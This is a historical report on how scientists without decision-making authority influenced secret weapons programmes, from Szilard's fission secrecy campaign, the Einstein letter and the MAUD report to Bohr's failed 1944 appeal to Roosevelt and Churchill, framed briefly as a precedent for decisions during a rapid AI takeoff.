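# Outside scientists' influence on fast-moving secret weapons and technology programmes

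## Who counts as an outside scientist, and how can influence be shown?

Scientists have tried to steer secret weapons and technology programmes since the Second World War, when governments first ran such programmes on an industrial scale. Most of these scientists had no power to make decisions. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, warned Roosevelt and Churchill about an atomic arms race in 1944. In later decades, American academics in the JASON group studied classified problems for the Pentagon, and the Pugwash conferences brought Western and Soviet scientists together to talk about nuclear weapons. Many of these people got a hearing, but it is much harder to establish how often they changed a decision.

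Artificial intelligence has made the question practical again. An AI takeoff is a period when AI capabilities rise very quickly, largely because AI systems do AI research. During a takeoff, a few people in companies and governments might make the important decisions quickly and partly in secret, while most of the scientists who understand the risks have no say. Earlier secret weapons and technology programmes are probably the nearest precedent.

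### Two kinds of access

In this report, an outside scientist is one with no authority over the decision in question, even if he or she works on the programme every day and understands it better than anyone in government. The decider is the person or small group whose approval settles the matter, such as a president, a cabinet committee or the leadership of a company.

Outside scientists differ in what they can find out and whom they can reach, and having one kind of access does not guarantee the other.

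Anyone who wants to see secret information first needs a clearance, which is official permission. A clearance is seldom enough, because secret programmes also practise compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information needed for his or her own task. A chemist who purifies uranium for a bomb, for example, does not learn the target or the date. Compartmentalisation limits what any one spy can give away, but it also makes advice worse. Someone who knows only one part of a programme cannot easily tell whether a fear about the whole programme is well founded, and decision-makers can dismiss the fear for that reason.

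Access to the decider depends on standing, an adviser's recognised claim on the decider's attention. Standing can come from an office, a commission to write a report, a scientific reputation or personal trust. It gets a scientist heard but does not ensure that the decider follows the advice. Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* (2016) drew on former advisers' recollections and concluded that an adviser has to cultivate trust and accept that the president will sometimes reject their advice.

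Four types of outside scientist recur in the history. The first is the project scientist, who works inside the programme but has no authority. The best-known example is Leo Szilard, who helped to build the first nuclear reactor in Chicago for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. He knew his part of the work well, but officially he could reach the president only through laboratory directors and generals, any of whom could block him.

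A cleared consultant comes from a university or company, sees only the information needed for a particular question, and normally reports to the office that hired them. Bohr was a consultant at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. His reputation allowed him to reach two heads of government, which most consultants cannot do.

An official part-time adviser sits on a committee with a recognised right to address the decision-maker. The physicist Richard Garwin, for example, served on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which Eisenhower made his personal panel after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard dean and veteran adviser, thought the committee's specialised knowledge mattered less than its role as a "transducer" between expert panels and generalist politicians.

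The last kind of outside scientist is the uncleared critic, who has neither secret information nor a formal route to decision-makers. The standard example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who warned about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. Such critics work from published material and usually reach decision-makers through newspapers, Congress or the courts.

In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (1974), the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel argued that senior officials usually have plenty of information, but that it has passed through several layers of subordinates who can each remove parts of it. Someone whose career does not depend on how the advice is received can get around that filter. Officials also turn to scientists to make their decisions easier to defend. A former assistant secretary of commerce said that the backing of the National Academy of Sciences let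 him face Congress with more confidence. A scientist's involvement in a decision is therefore weak evidence of influence, since the official may have already made up his mind and wanted a respected name to support the choice.

### Four tests

Political scientists who study lobbying have the same problem. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with their preferences, so a claim of influence is a claim about cause and effect. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, look for information that a group deliberately passes on and that changes what negotiators do. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing about green organisations and climate policy, complain that studies often confuse influence with access, activity or resources. Histories of science advice are open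 to the same confusion, because meetings with a president are much easier to document than changes in the president's thinking.

Four questions keep these things apart:

1. Did the advice reach the decider?
2. Did it arrive before the decision?
3. Did the decision move towards it?
4. Would the decision have been the same anyway?

The fourth question is about counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the advice. This question matters most and is the hardest to answer.

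An invented case shows how they work. A defence ministry is secretly building an aircraft with a small nuclear reactor on board, and the minister must approve a route for the first flight by 1 June. A draft order from February routes the flight over farmland. On 3 March Hallam, a reactor engineer whom the ministry has hired as a consultant, writes in a memorandum that a crash on land would contaminate a whole valley, so the aircraft should fly over the sea. The programme director puts one sentence from the memorandum, without Hallam's name, into a briefing that the minister reads on 20 May. On 1 June the minister approves the sea route.

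The advice reached the decider, but only as a single sentence without the reasoning. It arrived twelve days before the formal decision on 1 June. If the ministry had already built tracking stations along the coast in April, however, the real choice would have come before the briefing, and the signing on 1 June would only have formalised it. The decision did move towards Hallam's position, but a historian can see this only because the February draft survives.

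The assessment changes if the archive also contains a letter from early May in which the finance ministry told the minister that it would not cover the liability for a flight over land. The minister would then very likely have chosen the sea without Hallam, so Hallam's counterfactual influence is close to nothing, even though the advice passes the first three tests. Without the letter, the same events look like a success for Hallam. If Hallam writes in a memoir thirty years later that the flight moved out to sea after the warning, that will be true, but most readers will wrongly conclude that the warning caused the move.

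The third test can also miss real influence. Suppose the minister had kept the land route and Hallam had died believing the memorandum was wasted, but the air staff had been pressing for a flight over the capital and the one sentence in the briefing had stopped them. Dür makes the general point that a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. Influence can also come early, when someone draws up the list of options, and leave no trace of argument when the choice is made. A "no" on the third test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems until one knows what other options were being considered and who was pushing for them.

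In real cases, the answer to the fourth question is always a judgement. That judgement is better supported when the decision-maker's earlier position is on record, when nobody else was urging a similar course, and when the decision includes a feature of the advice that no other source had proposed.

### A skewed record

The evidence for these judgements is uneven because secret advice leaves few public records. Primack and von Hippel noted that most of PSAC's reports dealt with military matters and were still secret in 1974, so outsiders could judge only a minority of them. Dür points out that when researchers trace a decision step by step and find a gap in the evidence, they can mistake a lack of proof of influence for proof that there was none. Their histories then leave out influence that was exerted in private.

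Much of the remaining evidence comes from the participants. Advisers write the memoirs and have reason to remember the meetings that went well, while politicians have reason to remember deciding alone. Memory is also unreliable without any such motive. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* against the planned American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which was meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The article was partly based on a talk both had given the previous December. *The Advisor's Dilemma* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) cites an account in which Bethe said he had spent the ten days before the talk telephoning defence officials to urge them to clear it. Garwin said he had submitted his text only for comment. Both men were honest and were speaking within about four years of the event, but they disagreed about whether they had asked permission.

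The choice of cases can also distort the findings. Historians return to famous episodes, and an episode rarely becomes famous because a memorandum was ignored. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies that had picked their cases by outcome. When she used cases picked without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed in all three. Dür sees a related bias in case studies of influence, which tend to focus on the conflicts that drew the most public attention.

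A sample of well-known cases can still show mechanisms, such as how a warning travelled, who stopped it and what made a president take it seriously. It can also refute a claim that something is necessary. For example, a single success by another route disproves the claim that no scientist ever succeeds without seeing the president in person. But the sample cannot give a success rate. If four of ten famous attempts worked, forty per cent is the rate for famous attempts only, since nobody has counted the attempts that left no trace. Even the mechanisms need some care. In *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), David Collier and James Mahoney argue that selection bias should worry even researchers who have no interest in generalising, and they warn about explanations built on extreme cases.

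### Confidential advice or public dissent

The best-known attempt to compare the two main routes, confidential advice and public action, also illustrates the problem. In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) studied American disputes over the supersonic transport aircraft (SST), the ABM system, pesticides, the herbicide 2,4,5-T, artificial sweeteners, chemical and biological weapons, and reactor safety. They reported that in every case officials had ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice, and that scientists had done far more to settle the outcome by informing the public and acting publicly than by advising in confidence.

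In an earlier article, *Public Interest Science*, von Hippel and Primack (1972) distinguished scientists by the route they take. "Insiders" advise executive officials, while "outsiders" take an issue to the public and Congress, and one person can be both at different times. Both groups are outside scientists in the sense defined above, because the insiders had no authority over the decisions either.

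Choosing between private advice and public criticism is hard because advisers who speak out tend to lose access that took years to earn, and may reasonably fear being replaced by a yes-man. Officials expect an adviser to accept the final decision quietly or leave the team. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, said that former colleagues looked at him as if he were an astronaut who had cut his own umbilical cord.

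Primack and von Hippel responded to three arguments for advisers keeping silent. The first was that advisers owe officials the confidentiality a lawyer owes a client. They replied that this makes the public the opposing party and leaves it with almost no lawyers. The second was that the president is elected and bears the responsibility, so the adviser need only keep him well informed. They called this a theory of elected dictatorship, and said that an adviser who knows more than other citizens has a larger duty to them. They took the third argument, that a lone scientist cannot win, more seriously. They conceded that a single petition or statement usually achieves nothing except to annoy the officials concerned, and that an adviser who wants to fight must be ready for a long campaign.

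Their sharpest point is that advisers compare speaking out now with staying inside on unequal terms. People in politics often cut their hopes by a factor of ten once a fight begins and they see how hard it is to get anything done. An adviser deciding whether to speak out uses that reduced estimate for speaking out, but keeps a rosy estimate of what he will achieve later by staying inside. The comparison therefore always favours silence, and he may have very little influence when he finally tries to use it. This seems right as a warning, though it does not show that the access was worthless.

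Some advisers argued in public while keeping what they had learned in confidence secret. Garwin chaired a confidential review of the SST for President Nixon, then testified to Congress against the aircraft using only public sources. He compared himself to a lawyer who can serve many clients as long as he does not pass one client's secrets to another. This approach requires public sources good enough to make the case, which are harder to find for a secret programme.

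The finding that public action mattered more may reflect the choice of cases. The researchers chose disputes that had already become national debates, which excluded any that had been settled privately. They acknowledged that they could as easily have listed public protests that had little effect. Their own example of the advisory system at its best also combined public action with private advice. In 1962 Garwin gave his PSAC colleagues copies of Rachel Carson's *New Yorker* articles on pesticides and pressed for an inquiry. The committee's report of May 1963 vindicated much of what she had written, and Kennedy, who would otherwise have had only the Department of Agriculture's reassuring advice, asked the agencies to act on it. Carson held no official position, but the committee would probably not have investigated without her.

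Pesticides were not secret, which affects how well the lesson applies to secret programmes. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *When Outsiders Can Be Effective*, found that in hard fights scientists did best when the public mood was ready, when ordinary people could see a danger to themselves, when a suitable forum such as a court existed, and when the scientists were credible. Secrecy undermines at least two of these conditions. People cannot fear a technology they have never heard of, and officials can always answer critics by hinting at facts the critics have not seen. Neither obstacle stopped the critics in the ABM dispute. The Johnson administration had decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, where residents could picture an accident, and Bethe and Garwin used unclassified information to explain how an attacker could get through.

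## How did scientists outside government start the atomic bomb programmes?

At the start of 1939 no government had an atomic bomb programme. Over the next three years a small number of physicists, many of them refugees from fascism, persuaded Britain and the United States to start one. A secret British calculation of how much uranium a bomb would need probably had more influence than their best-known effort, the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed.

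### Keeping fission out of the journals

Leo Szilard had worried about atomic bombs since 1933, when he thought of the chain reaction. If a neutron that struck a nucleus released two more neutrons, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the energy released would multiply. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he also proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science. The historian Alex Wellerstein defended them in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, which Katja Grace conducted in 2014 for a study of Szilard. He pointed out that no known reaction behaved as the patent required and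 that Szilard planned to begin his search with the wrong elements.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, which gave Szilard a reaction that might sustain the chain reaction he had been seeking. By then he was in New York without a job. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was also looking for neutrons released by fission, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

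The Columbia group had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to the journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them while friendly laboratories exchanged manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results.

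Joliot refused the plan because he disliked secrecy on principle and needed published discoveries to raise money for nuclear power research. He had also seen a news report that wrongly suggested Americans had already announced the main result. Szilard's lack of standing hurt him as much as any weakness in his argument. Weart notes that, as far as the French could tell, the plan came from two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and that they might have found it more plausible from Fermi or Bohr.

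On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one scientist wrote to the education ministry and two others wrote to the War Office. Szilard had nearly stopped the publication that set off official research in both countries. It is doubtful how much delay he could have achieved, though, because Badash (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that the possibility of a fission bomb was already common knowledge in 1939.

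Szilard had more success keeping research secret in 1940. In February he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and a student then discovered that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor, and Szilard asked them not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually took Szilard's side. In late May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that suggested a route to plutonium, the easier of the two bomb materials to make.

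The American government would not impose censorship when Szilard asked for it in April. An admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves instead. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged this through a National Research Council committee that screened papers for the journals. German troops were overrunning France, and editors who might have refused a year earlier agreed within weeks.

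Weart thinks the silence about carbon may have affected the war. German scientists got their own carbon measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate figure in the *Physical Review* and the Germans apparently missed it.

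Grace assessed both efforts in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI. According to MIRI's summary, *New report*, she concluded that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. She rated the campaign against publication more highly because it probably slowed the German project in expectation, though that may not have mattered much, since the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign was Szilard's most important contribution, because the physicists' self-censorship gradually grew into the Manhattan Project's secrecy system.

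### The Einstein letter

In July 1939 Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, visited Einstein at his summer cottage on Long Island. According to Stoff's *The "Einstein Letter"*, Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it now controlled, and Szilard took this as a sign of a German bomb project. He first wanted Einstein to write to the Belgian queen mother about the uranium in the Congo, but the plan grew into a letter to Roosevelt. Szilard drafted it and Einstein signed it on 2 August. Szilard relied on Einstein's reputation because Roosevelt knew of Einstein but had never heard of Szilard. Szilard also thought, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, that Einstein was unusual among scientists because he wasn't afraid of making a fool of himself.

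Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the president, took the letter to the White House on 11 October, ten weeks after Einstein signed it and more than a month after war had begun in Europe. In it, Einstein asked for coordination between the government and the physicists, money for experiments, and attention to the supply of uranium. In Wellerstein's *FDR and the bomb* (2016), Sachs recalls Roosevelt agreeing that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up". Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which met ten days later under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards.

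The letter did well on the first three tests. Roosevelt heard the advice in person, before he had any policy on fission, and he granted much of what the physicists wanted, though they had not asked for much. The committee's job was to find out whether bombs were worth worrying about, and it seldom met. According to Ord's figures, the United States spent only about $15 million on the work before September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much over the next three years.

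The letter looks less important on the fourth test. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) argues that little would have changed without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and something like the committee might have appeared anyway. The Naval Research Laboratory was looking into the subject, and in 1940 Roosevelt created a new body for military research that would have taken it up. Ord, by contrast, credits Szilard and his friends with the largest role in getting the government involved. Wellerstein accepts that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. Grace concluded that the letter led to the committee, but that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. The evidence from 1941 supports her, and the committee may even have delayed the acceleration, because Briggs held back the British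 report that caused it.

### A pound of uranium

Until 1940 most physicists who imagined an atomic bomb thought it would use tons of natural uranium. Einstein's letter referred to "a large mass of uranium" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets*, 2019) and warned that such bombs might be too heavy to carry by air. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, asked instead what would happen if someone separated out uranium-235, the lighter form that splits most readily and makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium.

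In a small lump of uranium-235, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit a nucleus, and the reaction dies out. Above a certain critical size, enough of them hit for the reaction to grow. In their *Memorandum* of March 1940, Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical size at about a pound and the explosion as equivalent to 1,000 tons of dynamite. They thought that separating the uranium-235 would take several months at best and that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive". They also said that the critical size was the weak point in their argument, and that separating a small sample would settle it.

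Frisch and Peierls were right to be cautious about that number. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) shows that it was far too low, although their physics was fundamentally sound. Their colleague Mark Oliphant passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser to the government. The resulting committee, which became known by the code name MAUD, first met on 10 April 1940, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008).

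The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 it had concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb equal to 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant that could supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. Imperial Chemical Industries, after consulting an engineer from another firm, estimated that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee asked for a decision and warned that any delay now would delay the weapon by the same amount.

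These numbers changed what officials had to decide. Ord compares a government's position before anyone knew whether a bomb was feasible to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. A government that spent too little, or backed something impossible, would lose its money and have no weapon. A warning that a bomb might be possible does not reduce that risk, and the natural response is to fund a little more research, as Roosevelt did. With an estimate of how much material a bomb needs, what it would cost and when it could be ready, officials can compare it with other wartime spending, and other experts can check the estimate.

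The estimates had this effect even though they were inaccurate. By Ord's figures, the plant that the United States later built by the method MAUD recommended accounted for about a quarter of the American bomb programme's total cost of $1.83 billion. That share is more than twenty times the British estimate at the wartime exchange rate, although the American plant was not built to the same specification. If the committee had known the real cost, its report might have been much less persuasive.

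### How the case reached Roosevelt

Vannevar Bush mattered most in the United States. He was an engineer who ran the new organisation for military research and had regular access to Roosevelt. He took over the Uranium Committee in 1940 but was not yet convinced that a bomb was worth the effort. Ord lists him with Briggs among those who held the programme back, whereas Wellerstein told Grace that Bush was probably the most important person in getting the Manhattan Project started. Both descriptions are fair if they refer to different times, since Bush's view changed in the second half of 1941.

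Before the British findings arrived, Bush's American advisers had given him little reason to hurry. That spring, Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* concentrated on a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, which Compton expected within about 18 months. That could provide power but not a bomb that an aircraft could carry. A second review in July disappointed Bush. Days later, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, his London office sent him a draft of the British findings. Bush, his deputy James Conant and Roosevelt took them seriously because they respected the scientists behind them.

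The official copy had gone to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. In August Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist, about the results, and Lawrence pressed the case in Washington. After the war Szilard suggested that Congress create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first. Bush already had the draft, so Oliphant probably mattered mainly because he turned Lawrence and other respected Americans into advocates whom Bush could not easily ignore.

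Bush took the case to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, and the president approved a larger and faster research effort but did not yet agree to build a bomb. He approved that in June 1942, when he returned a report by Bush and Conant on full-scale production with "VB OK FDR" written on the cover letter. According to Wellerstein, Bush would often bring Roosevelt an idea, get his agreement and then present it to everyone else as the president's own, which made it hard to oppose. By this point Bush was barely an outside scientist, because he controlled the research and chose which experts the president heard, though he could not commit the country to a bomb.

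The MAUD work clearly passes the first three tests. Its findings reached Roosevelt through Bush about three months after the committee finished its report, and the American programme turned from reactors towards a bomb. The evidence on the fourth test is also unusually good, because Compton's review shows what American scientists were recommending before the British report arrived. The new plan included an idea that the Americans had not considered in two years of work, a uranium-235 bomb that used fast neutrons. Wellerstein thinks it unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without the British push. America's entry into the war in December 1941 might have started a serious programme anyway, but the first bomb was tested only in July 1945, so even a short delay could have made it too late to use in the war.

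Wellerstein argues that the programme would have begun without Szilard, because this British route did not depend on the Einstein letter. Szilard's years of preparation let him understand the danger within days of hearing about fission, but the government committed itself because of other people's calculations.

The letter, the memorandum and the MAUD report each offered a government at war, or afraid of a German bomb, a capability that it wanted. Szilard's 1945 petition against using the bomb on Japan offered no such capability. In the memorandum, Frisch and Peierls also warned that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians and that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". The MAUD Committee took up their physics and their sense of urgency, but its recommendations do not mention that concern.

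## What did Bohr ask of Roosevelt and Churchill, and why did they refuse?

In 1944 Niels Bohr asked Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union that they were building an atomic bomb, and to do so before it was ready. His proposal did not involve sharing technical details. He wanted talks on controlling the weapon to begin while the three countries were still allies against Germany.

Bohr thought that countries would eventually have to share information, but only as part of an agreement that protected all of them. According to a 1964 essay in The New York Review of Books by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, someone with Roosevelt's authority would first talk privately to Stalin, or to someone who could speak for him. The public would hear about it only if the two sides reached an understanding and the bomb worked. Some accounts make the proposal sound more reckless than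 it was. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), for example, describes Bohr as urging open sharing of the technology with all nations.

### Bohr's argument

Bohr learned how far the bomb project had advanced when he reached England in October 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark. He set out his reasoning in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944 and later published long extracts from it in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950).

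Bohr expected the American and British lead to be temporary. The project was enormous, but it was still smaller than people might have expected, and the scientists kept finding easier ways to make the material and to increase its effects. He therefore thought other industrial countries would be able to build bombs too, and that what followed could be "a perpetual menace to human security".

Ordinary arms control would not prevent a race, because countries could prepare for one in secret. To rule that out, governments would have to open their factories and military preparations to one another. Bohr accepted that no government would normally agree to this, but he thought they might if the danger was great enough and everyone received a guarantee of security in return. The bomb could therefore give rival countries a new reason to cooperate. He also thought it would be informative to make an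 offer, because governments could find out whether the others were sincere only by discussing what each would concede.

Bohr argued that the approach had to come early. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he warned that if the allies waited until preparations for a race were well advanced, their invitation might look like "an attempt at coercion". An early conversation could be limited to what each country would do if the possibilities that physicists already knew in outline became real. Scientists who had worked together before the war could make the first contact without committing anyone.

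The argument is weakest on how the Soviet Union would respond. Bohr wrote that there were many reasons to believe other countries would welcome the approach and cooperate loyally, but he gave few of them. He was not naive about the Soviet Union, where he had close friends among the physicists. According to Oppenheimer, he knew that openness would be out of character for the Soviet government, and hoped that the offer might change its character. But in the extracts he published, he did not say what the allies should do if Stalin agreed to talk and built a bomb anyway.

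Bohr also left much for the reader to infer. The extracts never name the Soviet Union. In them, he wrote of "an early initiative from the side" that had taken the lead, rather than asking directly for someone to speak to Stalin.

### From Anderson's office to Hyde Park

*Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) uses British archives to show that senior officials managed much of Bohr's campaign, which historians have often described as the crusade of one idealistic physicist. The most important official was Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who ran the British atomic project and had studied the chemistry of uranium. Bohr wrote to him in February 1944 that the problem had been continually on his mind since Anderson had confided his own concern about it. Hymans concludes that Anderson set Bohr thinking about international control. The letter doesn't quite prove that, since the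 two men had talked several times and nobody recorded who raised the subject first, but it shows that Bohr had an ally in the cabinet from the beginning.

In Washington, the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, and his deputy, Ronald Campbell, helped Bohr clarify his ideas and kept him from approaching Roosevelt too soon. Bohr also talked to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of the president who had already heard about the project in general terms. Frankfurter described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944, and Roosevelt replied with an encouraging message for Bohr to take back to London.

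Meanwhile Anderson tried to persuade Churchill. In a memorandum of 21 March he wrote that the long-term choice was between international control and an arms race with the Soviets. He asked Churchill to brief the War Cabinet and the military chiefs and to have the Foreign Secretary organise a study, and he cautiously suggested inviting the Russians to help design a control scheme. Lord Cherwell, the Oxford physicist who was Churchill's scientific adviser, supported him. Churchill refused, writing "What can they do about it?" next to the suggestion that more people should know about the bomb. Anderson tried again in April, and Churchill refused again.

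Anderson's group then appealed to Bohr's scientific reputation. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, and Sir Henry Dale, president of the Royal Society, both wrote to Churchill on Bohr's behalf, and Churchill agreed to see him on 16 May with Cherwell present. The meeting lasted half an hour, and Churchill kept interrupting Bohr to talk to Cherwell about other things. When Bohr asked at the end whether he might send a letter, Churchill replied that he would be honoured to receive one, "but not about politics". Bohr said afterwards that Churchill had "scolded us like two schoolboys".

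Bohr sent the letter on 22 May. The *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944) mostly describes the laboratories and factories he had seen in America and compares modern physicists with the alchemists. It includes the first step of his argument, that the work was proving easier than expected and that this mattered for any future competition and for control. But it asks Churchill for nothing and never mentions the Soviet Union. It ends with the message from Frankfurter that Roosevelt saw both grave dangers and unique opportunities in the bomb and hoped to deal with them together with Churchill. Bohr had more or less obeyed the order to keep off politics, so nobody could have worked out from the letter what he wanted.

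The officials then thought of having Roosevelt raise the matter, since Churchill could not ignore the president. In June, Churchill agreed to discuss the postwar problem when the two leaders next met. Frankfurter passed Bohr's July memorandum to Roosevelt, who saw Bohr on 26 August and left him greatly encouraged. Bohr wrote to Roosevelt again on 7 September, in a letter that a Soviet physics journal later published as *The letter of Niels Bohr to President Roosevelt of the USA*. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr suggested after the meeting that scientists who knew and trusted one another could help prepare the ground for the statesmen. Oppenheimer suspected that this suggestion did harm.

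Later that month Churchill visited Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, where the two men initialled a short note of what they had agreed, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). In the first clause they rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb project with a view to an international agreement on its control and use. They would keep the project secret, and when a bomb was ready they might, "after mature consideration", use it against the Japanese. In the second they agreed to continue British and American collaboration after the war. In the third they called for inquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

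Sources date the note to either 18 or 19 September. Churchill enclosed a photograph of it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The heading gives the 18th, but John Martin of Churchill's staff had written "actually 19th" in the margin. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit also places the atomic discussion on the 19th. Roosevelt kept no minutes, so anyone explaining the decision has to rely on what the two men said and did before and after it.

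### Explaining the refusal

People who dealt with Bohr often blamed his way of speaking. Before the May meeting, Dale warned Cherwell about Bohr's vagueness and "inarticulate whisper". Halifax reported that he and Campbell had to work hard to follow Bohr's thinking. Meade (2023), in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, reproduces a talk in which Oppenheimer recalled seeing General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, limping stiffly to the laboratory after a train journey with Bohr, which Groves explained by saying he had been listening to Bohr.

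Some of the confusion was serious. The leaders rejected the idea of informing "the world", which Bohr had not proposed. A few days later, Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, wrote that he believed Bohr wanted to disclose the bomb at once, use it as a threat against Germany, and have Britain and America keep the peace after the war by controlling it. Such British and American control was nearly the opposite of Bohr's plan. Still, Bohr's manner cannot explain Churchill's refusal, because Anderson had already put the same case to Churchill plainly in writing, and Churchill had turned it down twice before he met Bohr.

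Anderson's failure also suggests that Bohr's lack of office does not fully explain Churchill's refusal. Churchill did dislike hearing about politics from scientists. Steven Shapin, reviewing Graham Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* in the London Review of Books, cites a 1937 article in which Churchill declared that they should have no more influence on government policy than dentists. But Anderson was one of the most powerful ministers in the government, and Churchill probably trusted Cherwell more than any other scientist, yet neither man got further with him than Bohr did.

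Suspicion about Bohr's Soviet contacts mattered more at Hyde Park than it had earlier. In the spring of 1944 the Soviet embassy in London gave Bohr a letter from the physicist Pyotr Kapitza inviting him to work in Russia. Bohr sent a friendly reply but did not go. He had also discussed the bomb with Frankfurter, who had no official reason to know about it, and was now proposing that scientists make contact across borders. A security-minded leader could easily have found this alarming. Such suspicion probably explains the third clause, but Churchill had first rejected Anderson's proposal in March, before Bohr returned to London and received the invitation. Hymans suggests instead that the clause singled out Bohr because Churchill did not want an open fight with Anderson and the other officials behind him. That is plausible, but Hymans infers it from the politics of the situation and has no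 document in which Churchill gives this reason.

Churchill probably refused because he wanted the bomb to remain an exclusively British and American project. At Quebec in August 1943, he and Roosevelt had agreed that neither country would pass atomic information to anyone else without the other's consent. Talks with Stalin would have opened that partnership to the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about why Churchill valued it so much. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, as Hymans summarises them, argue that he saw the bomb early on as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. A draft letter of March 1945 supports their view. In it, Churchill writes that even six months' secrecy would matter "should it come to a show-down with Russia".

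Hymans thinks that Churchill cared mainly about permanently uniting Britain and America, and did not understand what the bomb would do to international politics until he read the full report of the first test on 22 July 1945. Churchill's remark to Cherwell about Bohr fits this view. *Politics or physics?* (DeGroot, 2013) quotes him as saying that the bomb would simply be bigger than existing ones and involved "no difference in the principles of war". Hymans also points out that Churchill took nearly three weeks to answer the first American request for British consent to bombing Japan, but this is weaker evidence because the war in Europe was ending at the time. Churchill's journalism counts against Hymans, since Churchill had been writing about the terrible power of atomic explosives since the 1920s. Whether or not Hymans is right, Churchill had a reason to refuse that had nothing to do with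 how well Bohr argued.

Roosevelt's refusal is harder to explain. He often let visitors leave thinking that he agreed with them, and Bohr probably mistook a sympathetic hearing for support. Less than four weeks after their meeting, the president signed a paper ordering inquiries into Bohr. On 22 September he asked Bush and Cherwell whether Bohr could be trusted and how Frankfurter had found out about the project. In the same conversation he favoured a complete exchange of atomic information with Britain after the war and said the British Empire needed to be kept strong. Roosevelt apparently had no settled view on telling the Soviets about the project. Churchill did, and he spoke to Roosevelt after Bohr had.

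Another reason for the refusal was that Bohr's British advisers took him around Bush and Conant, who normally advised the president on the bomb. Conant's biographer James Hershberg thinks Bohr might have been received much more warmly if he had briefed Conant first. Hymans agrees, but adds that Churchill was determined to keep the matter between himself and Roosevelt, so Bohr's advisers felt they had to approach the two leaders directly. This got Bohr to both leaders within about three and a half months, but it meant that none of the president's usual advisers on the bomb was ready to defend his plan when Churchill argued against it.

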